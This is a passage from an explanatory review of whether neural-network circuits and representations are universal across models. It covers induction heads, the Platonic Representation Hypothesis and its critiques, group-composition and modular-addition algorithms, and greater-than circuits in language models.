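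Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from image-recognition networks. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of such a network learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. Olah and colleagues argued that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for the agreement between networks to stop at the first layer. They found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks of different designs. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail borders on a smooth area, which helps find the edges of objects against a blurred background. A couple of low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of training images. Changing the image collection is the closest parallel here to changing a language model's training text.

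Olah and colleagues called the evidence for this view anecdotal. They thought a proper test would require characterising several features and showing that the same features form in many models, connected by the same pattern of weights. Correlated responses are not enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would usually respond to the same pictures.

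If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for them in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models that are particularly important to society and hope that those stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch for each model.

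They did not think that circuits research would collapse without universality. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, arguing that efforts to understand large language models would then be "practically doomed to failure", since each network could have its own procedure for every task. This seems too strong. The account of how GPT-2 small picks out "Mary" would still be true if no other model worked that way, though it would be worth much less.

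### Why different text might produce the same circuit

The case for universality begins with the fact that training on dissimilar corpora can reward the same computation. A news report about a trial keeps repeating the defendant's name, and a children's story keeps repeating "Lily". In both, a model that can copy from earlier in the text makes better predictions than one that can't.

The next step in the argument is that a transformer has few efficient ways to perform that computation. Continuing a repeated phrase requires attention heads in at least two layers, as in the induction circuit, and this requirement rules out most conceivable designs. A model could instead memorise what tends to follow each name, but that would use far more of its weights and would fail on any name that wasn't in its training text.

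Finally, training has to reach the simpler solution. Each update changes the weights to reduce the prediction error. A general copying rule helps on every passage that repeats anything, so updates from very different passages all move the weights towards it, whereas memorising one pair of words helps only where that pair occurs.

Any of these steps can fail. Learning to complete legal citations doesn't help a model predict children's stories, for example. Some tasks may have two simple solutions, and chance could decide which one a model learns. A model may also be too small for the solution. So the argument supports convergence only on tasks that help predict both corpora, in models large enough to learn the solution, and it is strongest where one solution is much simpler than the rest.

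### Induction heads in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues provided the founding evidence from language models. They followed four series of transformers, 34 models in total, through training. In two of the series, the models had one to six layers, and only one of these series included MLP layers. A third ranged from a four-layer model with 13 million parameters to a 40-layer model with 13 billion, and the fourth tested a change to the architecture. Most of the models were trained on a mixture of filtered web pages, internet books and smaller sources, with about 10% Python code.

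The heads in each model were scored on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that they could not rely on memorised word patterns. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed the current token last time, which is the token induction would predict. A second score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head that does both counts as an induction head.

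They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early on. With $L_i$ as the average loss on the $i$-th token, the measure is

$\text{in-context learning} = L_{50} - L_{500}$

where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, in units called nats. Early in training this was below 0.15 nats. Then, within a short window, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there, in two-layer models and in the 13-billion-parameter model alike. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the right token's probability is typically about 1.5 times higher at the 500th position than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of this.

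Two things happening together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. First, they let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the model learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change gives a single layer information that normally takes two layers to obtain. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Second, they ablated heads one at a time in the small models, running more than 50,000 ablations. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They ran no ablations on the large series because the compute required grows faster than model size.

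Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

These grades concern what induction heads do inside a model. The evidence for universality is simpler. Induction heads appeared in every model with enough layers. Other researchers have found them too. In comments published with the study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that they appeared reliably in two-layer models without MLP layers. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found heads that met the definition in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, the architecture that TinyStories-33M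 uses.

As a control, Olsson and colleagues trained another set of small models on internet books alone, and the abrupt change developed in the same way. Induction heads therefore don't depend on web pages or computer code being in the training text. This is a mild test, though, because the original mixture also contained internet books. Each model was also trained only once, so there are no repeat runs for comparison.

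The heads formed at different depths in different models. In the small models without MLP layers, they formed in the last layer, while in the 24- and 40-layer models most formed in the first half of the layers.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A broader argument for convergence concerns representations, the vectors in which networks encode their inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different media, such as photographs and text.

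Their main measure looks at nearest neighbours. Two models encode the same $n$ items (or, for an image model and a language model, $n$ images and their captions). For each item $i$, one lists the $k$ items closest to it in each model and checks how many appear on both lists:

$s = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \dfrac{|N_k^{A}(i) \cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more like one another. Language models that predicted text better were more closely aligned with vision models, although the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers left open whether the gap between that score and 1 was noise or a real difference.

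"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) gives three reasons to expect more convergence as models and datasets grow. First, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so more varied data leaves fewer to choose from. Second, if there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it. Third, neural networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and this tendency grows with size, so a large model doesn't use its spare capacity for a needlessly complex fit.

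They also proved a result for an idealised learner, which learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under certain assumptions, the similarity it assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ is

$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If images and text both record every event in the world without loss, the two have the same co-occurrences, so learners trained on either end up with the same similarities. Colours give some support to this. Huh and colleagues derived a map of colours from how often they occur together in photographs and another from language, and both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

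The same formula can predict that models trained on two text corpora will learn different representations. In an invented example, "wolf" makes up one word in 1,000 in both corpora, but near "forest" it makes up one word in 50 in the stories and one in 250 on the web. The pointwise mutual information of the two words is then log 20, or 3.0, in the stories and log 4, or 1.4, on the web. Two perfect learners, one trained on each corpus, would represent the pair differently because the corpora describe different worlds.

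Huh and colleagues suggest that two models can align only as far as the information their inputs share and each model's capacity allow. They restrict their argument to systems optimised to do well on many tasks. A small model trained on children's stories has narrow data and little capacity, so their reasons for convergence apply to it only weakly. If its circuits didn't match those of a web-text model, a defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that it never predicted a match.

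### How much do representations converge?

The measurements are in dispute. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which larger models can look more alike without being so. First, with a fixed number of inputs, unrelated representations get higher CKA scores as they get wider. Second, deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so reporting only the best pair gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

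To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that images no longer went with their own descriptions, and recalculated the scores many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 after correction if $\tau$ is 0.4. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and see it as refining the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

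Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that the original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In a pool that small, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a pool of 15 million, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. With ten neighbours per item, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the pool grew. They also found that the upward trend with language ability levels off in recent models.

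However, agreement between models trained on the same medium stayed stable as the pool grew. This is relevant to comparing a web-text model with a story model, since both learn from text. The most damaging result for the Platonic hypothesis is about images and language, and it does not settle how closely two language models agree.

Part of the correction may itself be misleading. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the maximum taken over layers can by itself remove the growth in CKA, so they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between CKA and the neighbour measure is hard to interpret because they differ both in scale and in what they compare. Researchers still disagree widely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear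 Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation.

### Similar representations, different circuits

Even a decisive result about representations would not settle whether models converge on the same circuits, because a representation doesn't show which components produced it or which ones use it.

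For example, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of an induction mechanism that uses arithmetic on positions instead of previous-token heads. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. Both mechanisms copy the same token to the same place, so two models that use different mechanisms could have nearly identical representations from that layer onwards. Ablating the previous-token heads would break the usual mechanism but not the position-based one.

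The usual way of measuring alignment makes this problem worse. Gröger and colleagues, following Huh and colleagues, averaged a language model's vectors over all the tokens in a caption to get one vector per caption. But the IOI circuit works by moving information between particular positions, and averaging discards which position held what information.

Similar behavior does not guarantee similar representations either. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behaved alike although their representations were misaligned. Still, convergent representations make universal circuits somewhat more plausible, because components in two models have less room to differ if they receive similar inputs and have to produce similar outputs.

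### More precise versions of the hypothesis

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a recent defence of universality, argues from experiments on a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M that models retrained with different random seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so one could rotate every vector in it and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the predictions. A feature such as "this name has already occurred" may therefore point in unrelated directions in two models until a rotation aligns one model's features with the other's. On this account, tools that work on activations should transfer between models better than component ablations do. However, the experiments varied the random seed, not the training text, so they do not show that a rotation would also align models trained on different text.

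Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made probably the most impressive comparison across architectures in *Towards Universality*. They compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba, a model of similar size that has no attention heads and instead carries a running state from token to token. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models and looked for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 they found when they ran the same search on a Pythia model trained from a different random seed. A second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia gave 0.81.

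Mamba also had an induction circuit with much the same structure as a transformer's. But Mamba often stored information about a token at the next position, which transformers tended not to do.

This is limited evidence about the effect of training text, for two reasons. The features that matched best were mostly simple, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, and more complex features matched less well. Both models were also trained on the Pile, with the same tokenizer. They may resemble each other because they learned from the same text, in which case a change of corpus could matter more than a change of architecture.

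*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes a weak form of universality, the view that models converge on the same algorithms, from a strong form, the view that their internal representations converge too. It finds that attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, which supports the weak form. It finds less evidence for the strong form, and that evidence depends on how researchers measure convergence. If only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model might not carry over to another.

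## The view that models share algorithms but not components

Two models might follow the same steps on a task even though no component in one has an exact counterpart in the other. This middle position is usually called weak universality. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, define it as the view that common principles govern how networks solve a task, but that each network implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Strong universality is the view that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists hyperparameters, random seeds and architecture as examples of what could make circuits differ under weak universality. Training text isn't among its examples, but the definition doesn't exclude it.

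If weak universality is right, a researcher who has described an algorithm's steps in a model trained on web text could apply that description to a model trained on stories, but would have to find the components again.

### Group composition

Chughtai and colleagues chose group composition because they wanted a task for which they could list every solution a network might learn. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 7 plus 8 gives 3. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called $S_5$, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements, $a$ and $b$, and has to output their product $ab$.

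Chughtai and colleagues trained the main network on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs in $S_5$ and tested it on the rest. It was much simpler than a language model, with no attention heads and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron applied a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network memorised its training pairs early on. Much later, it quite suddenly started to get the other pairs right, a pattern known as grokking.

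The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose uses representations in the mathematical sense, which has nothing to do with a network's activation vectors. Here a representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
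3. For each candidate answer $c$, multiply the result by $\rho(c^{-1})$, the matrix of the element that undoes $c$, and add up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the trace, is the candidate's score.

In symbols,

$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$

The trace is largest when $abc^{-1}$ is the element that changes nothing, which is the case when $c = ab$.

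On the clock, the matrix for hour $h$ can be a rotation by $30h$ degrees. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$, so the score of candidate $c$ is $2\cos(30^\circ \times (a+b-c))$. For 7 plus 8, the angle for candidate 3 is 360 degrees, a full turn, so it scores 2. Candidates 2 and 4 are 30 degrees from a full turn and score 1.73. Candidate 9, on the opposite side of the clock from 3, scores −2.

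Another network could rotate by 150 degrees per hour instead. The answer 3 would still score 2, but the runners-up would now be 8 and 10. A network that used only 60 degrees per hour would fail, because 3 and 9 would both score 2. These rotation speeds correspond to different irreducible representations, meaning ones that don't break down into smaller ones. Every finite group has a limited number of these, and each gives its own version of the algorithm. A network can use several versions at once and add their scores. On the weak view, these versions are the "family" of algorithms, and different networks use different members of it.

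The second step is the difficult one, since a layer of ReLU neurons has no direct way to multiply two inputs. The simplest case is the sign representation of $S_5$, which assigns $+1$ to a rearrangement made up of an even number of swaps and $-1$ to one made up of an odd number. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the signs of the two inputs, four neurons are enough:

$2 s_a s_b = \text{ReLU}(s_a+s_b) + \text{ReLU}(-s_a-s_b) - \text{ReLU}(s_a-s_b) - \text{ReLU}(-s_a+s_b)$

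When both signs are $+1$, the first neuron outputs 2 and the others output 0. When the signs differ, one of the last two outputs 2 and the next layer subtracts it. The main network used seven neurons for this, and other networks often used exactly four. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe a version that needs only two neurons and a bias term, so even the product of two signs has more than one implementation.

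The sign alone can't solve the task, because it only narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 rearrangements. Most of the main network's neurons (119) handled the "standard" representation, which uses 4×4 matrices. The sign and standard representations together accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Ablating the standard representation of $ab$ in the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Ablating the parts of the hidden layer that encoded $a$ or $b$ separately had no effect, as expected if the network uses the algorithm.

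### What stayed the same and what varied

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four random seeds for each, using both the simple network and a one-layer transformer. All the networks used the representation algorithm. They also trained 50 simple networks on $S_5$ that differed only in their seed. Most of these learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard one, but some learned more. Several learned representations with 5×5 matrices, and none learned the one with 6×6 matrices. The networks reliably learned the sign representation first, but the order of the others was less regular. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simple networks, despite having more parameters.

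Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn the smallest matrices that could solve the task. Two representations had matrices of that size (4×4), the standard one and a variant called standard-sign, so networks should have learned each about equally often. But they learned the standard one much more often, and some learned larger matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that which valid solution a network learns is somewhat arbitrary, and took the results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

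Later work makes the set of representations a network learns look less arbitrary. Wu and colleagues calculated that the smallest complete circuit for the standard representation needs 25 neurons, while the one for standard-sign needs 100. A closely related measure of size puts the representations of $S_5$ in the same order as how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, under an idealised form of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) found that a similar network learns representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

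Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, went furthest, by calculating before training where a network's embeddings would end up. For $S_5$, this calculation left two representations tied. All 20 of their ordinary runs ended with the same one, and they could not explain why. However, they could reverse the outcome by slightly changing the starting embedding. By chance, about 13% of it normally lies in each representation's subspace. Raising that share to 15% for the other representation made the network end with that one in three of ten runs, and raising it to 18% did so in all five runs.

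These results support the weak view, because they suggest that one can sometimes predict which member of the family a network will learn. They also suggest how training text could matter. If children's stories made one way of keeping track of names easier or more useful than another, models trained on them might learn it more often. This is speculation, because the experiments did not test the effect of changing the kind of data. All the networks trained on a given group learned from random samples of the same multiplication table.

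### Algorithms that outlast their components

Chughtai and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to language models. The best evidence that they do comes from Tigges and colleagues, who followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They searched for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured task performance in models of up to 12 billion. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints. The four tasks were deliberately simple, so that small models could learn them:

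| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are |

Tigges and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) because patching every edge at every checkpoint would have taken far too long. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if each edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. It scores all the edges in a fixed number of passes through the model, however large the model is.

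Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Induction heads formed in most models after about 2 billion tokens, and the models gained the greater-than ability immediately afterward. Name movers formed during or just before the rise in IOI performance.

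The heads responsible for the task kept changing during training. Besides the name mover that lost its role partway through, the 160-million-parameter model had a successor head, 5.9, which promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Head 5.9 lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was acquiring it. Performance on the task stayed roughly stable.

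To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each stage of the IOI circuit came from the expected heads. They did this at every checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The shares did not shift dramatically, even when heads swapped roles. Larger models tended to spread the same roles over more heads. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for the gendered-pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task.

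This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when different components take over carrying it out, but weaker evidence that the algorithm stayed the same in every detail. For example, the balance between the position and identity signals could shift without changing the shares, because the test for S-inhibition heads checked only that the position signal still had an effect, not how it compared with the identity signal. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

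More importantly, all the Pythia models learned from the same corpus, so the study cannot show that circuits are independent of training text. Tigges and colleagues' explanation for the shared timing even suggests that circuits depend on it. They propose that models learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text, in which case models trained on the same text would learn on similar schedules. A model trained on children's stories would presumably follow a different schedule. Such stories give plenty of practice with names but rarely mention how long a war lasted, so the model might never develop a greater-than circuit.

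### When two algorithms count as the same

One objection to weak universality is that whether it holds depends on how precisely one describes the algorithms. "Find the right name and output it" describes every model that can do IOI, but if the description includes every weight, no two separately trained models will share an algorithm. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) accordingly treats universality as a matter of degree, from exact formal equivalence to a shared high-level motif. Trott's functional axis has the same problem, because whether two heads have the same function depends on how narrowly one defines that function.

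Defenders of the weak view can reply that a description of an algorithm has to predict what specific interventions will do. For IOI, the more specific the description, the more it predicts:

| Description | A model it would exclude | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The model outputs the right name | One that fails the task | Nothing about the model's internals |
| It discards the repeated name and copies the other | One that avoids the most recent name | Repeating both names will confuse the model |
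| Some heads mark the repeated name, and later heads copy the unmarked one | One that promotes the right name without marking the wrong one | Patching in the mark from a sentence that repeats "Mary" will produce "John" |
| The mark depends more on position than on identity | One that relies mainly on identity | Inverting the position signal will do more damage than inverting the identity signal |

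The claim that a web-text model and a story model share an algorithm is trivial only in the first row. By the third row, it is a prediction about the inside of both models that could easily be false.

The group networks show how much this requirement matters. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network as Chughtai and colleagues, trained on the same task, and concluded that it was running a different algorithm. In their account, a typical neuron checks one fact about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves object 5 to place 1. The neuron receives two numbers. The first depends on where the first rearrangement puts object 5, and the second depends on which place's contents the second rearrangement moves to place 1. If the two places match, the numbers cancel. For example, the neuron might receive −2 if the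 first rearrangement puts object 5 in place 2, and +2 if the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

Most of the evidence for the representation algorithm fits this account equally well. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared facts of this kind also produces logits that correlate with the traces, so they looked for interventions that would distinguish the two accounts. If a neuron only needs to detect whether its inputs cancel, the sign of an uncancelled sum shouldn't matter. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should therefore help, because it keeps the size of negative sums instead of discarding them. Across 128 networks, this change left accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. The representation algorithm doesn't predict this improvement, because it doesn't specify how the neurons carry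 out the multiplication. Reversing the sign of both inputs had no effect, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero.

Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that they knew the cancellation account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction, so this evidence is not decisive. A successful prediction is weaker evidence for an account than a failed one is against it, because a different algorithm may predict the same thing.

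Wu and colleagues suggested a stricter test, that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. They combined the two earlier accounts into one and used it to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. For 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the guarantee was at least 95%, and the program took about a third as long as checking every pair. The cancellation account gave no useful guarantee for any network.

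For roughly half of the networks, though, Wu and colleagues' own account gave no useful guarantee either, and many of these networks departed from it in identifiable ways. Yet all 100 fit the looser descriptions from the two earlier studies, which were based on properties of individual neurons. Weak universality therefore seems right about these networks, but how much they share depends on how precisely one describes their algorithms. Rival algorithms for modular addition raise the same problem, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers rarely specify which kind of universality they mean.

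Researchers have no multiplication table to check a language model's algorithm against, so they rely on interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts with tokens of different frequencies. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found only at one frequency generally also helped at the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, the study also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and its tests detected that the rules used different mechanisms. Two circuits with different edges can therefore implement the same algorithm, as this view requires.

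But a single task can also involve more than one algorithm. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared variants of IOI, including one with three people. In each of the three models it tested, there were some pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other. If one model can use different mechanisms for different IOI sentences, a web-text model and a story model might share an algorithm on some of them and not on others. Researchers comparing the two models would have to test each variant separately, preferably after predicting what each intervention would do to both models.

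## The view that circuits depend on the particular model and its training

The third view holds that a circuit reflects the architecture, random seed, optimiser and text that produced one particular model. Unlike weak universality, it does not imply that two models will follow the same steps. On this view, the account of how GPT-2 small finds "Mary" is only a guess about any other model until someone checks that model.

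The argument is that training measures prediction error, which doesn't favour either of two mechanisms that predict equally well. Which one forms may then depend on details such as the starting weights or how easily the architecture can multiply two numbers. Defenders of universality can reply that one solution is often much simpler than the rest, as with induction. But for most tasks in ordinary language, nobody knows how many good solutions there are. Much of the agreement researchers have found also comes from models trained on the same corpus.

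If this view is right, we can't infer much from a model's accuracy about how it computes its answers. If a small change to a network's design can change how it computes an answer even when the training data stay the same, training it on children's stories instead of web pages could plausibly change the computation too.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known example comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so the sum wraps round after 58 as hours do after 12. Some networks had normal attention, while others had uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever its content. Both designs could reach perfect accuracy.

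The networks with normal attention appeared to add numbers by rotation, like the group-composition networks. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock algorithm. Adding angles requires multiplication, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Attention can do this because it multiplies one vector by weights computed from another.

Uniform attention rules that out, and those networks used a different method, the Pizza algorithm. On a 12-hour clock face, it adds 7 and 8 as follows:

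1. Place 7 and 8 on the rim, as the Clock does.
2. Take the midpoint of the straight line between them. It lies inside the face, in the direction of 7.5.
3. Double that direction. Twice 7.5 is 15, which is 3 on the clock.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 1.5, directly opposite 7.5. Doubling either direction gives 3. The network can approximate the doubling without multiplying its inputs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

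The two algorithms assign different logits to a candidate answer $c$:

$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$

$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$

Here $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, and the extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but only 0.26 for 5 and 10, which also add up to 3. It is 0 for 2 and 8, which are directly opposite each other, and for 3 and 9. Both pairs therefore have the same midpoint, and the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish them although their sums differ. Trained networks solve this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another.

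Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify the algorithm. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's logit was of the distance between the two inputs. A typical network with uniform attention scored 0.17, and one with normal attention scored 0.85. When they isolated single circles in the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

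To find out what selects between the algorithms, they replaced each grid of attention weights $M$ with a blend:

$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$

where $J$ is a grid of ones. Attention is normal when $\alpha$ is 1 and uniform when it is 0. As $\alpha$ rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at higher values of $\alpha$, probably because extra width strengthens the rest of the network more than it strengthens attention.

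Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Chance also matters, because the random starting weights of a two-layer network determine which rotation speeds it uses (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026).

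### One algorithm or two?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one looser algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem allows one to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a band of candidate answers that are close together on its circle. Neurons that use other circles respond to other bands, and the right answer gets the highest total because it lies in all of them.

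The paper acknowledges that very different circuits can produce these responses. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza fall under the middle view, in which models share an algorithm but implement it differently, rather than the third.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They grouped neurons that respond at the same rotation speed and examined the shape that each group's inputs form across all pairs of numbers. The Clock algorithm should produce a circle, and the Pizza algorithm a filled disc. They found a filled disc in both kinds of network, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

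Across hundreds of networks, neurons in the two designs also responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of numbers. The distance between the two designs' distributions was 0.03, on a standard measure where 0 means identical. Their distance from a third design, which receives its two inputs side by side, was 0.17 to 0.20.

But the same study contains evidence of a difference. Zhong and colleagues had also measured whether nudging the first number affects the output in the same way as nudging the second. The effects should match in the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the midpoint, but generally not in the Clock. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated this measurement, the two designs were 0.78 apart, which they call a very strong difference, although some networks overlapped. They also found a few neurons in the normal-attention networks that responded directly to the sum of the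 inputs, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication.

The Clock and the Pizza therefore seem to be related algorithms, though the choice of architecture seems to have made some difference. The example supports the third view less strongly than it appeared to in 2023. It also provides little direct evidence about the effect of training text, because the networks all learned the same addition table.

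### Greater-than in six language models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in full-sized language models. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer, "Yes" or "No", a higher logit than the wrong one. Each model was correct on at least 98% of 1,000 prompts. Four were Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the others were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2.

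For activation patching, the corrupted prompt swapped the two numbers, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The scores below show how much of the difference between the two runs each model's three most important heads restored when patched one at a time.

| Model | Accuracy | Top head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
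| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

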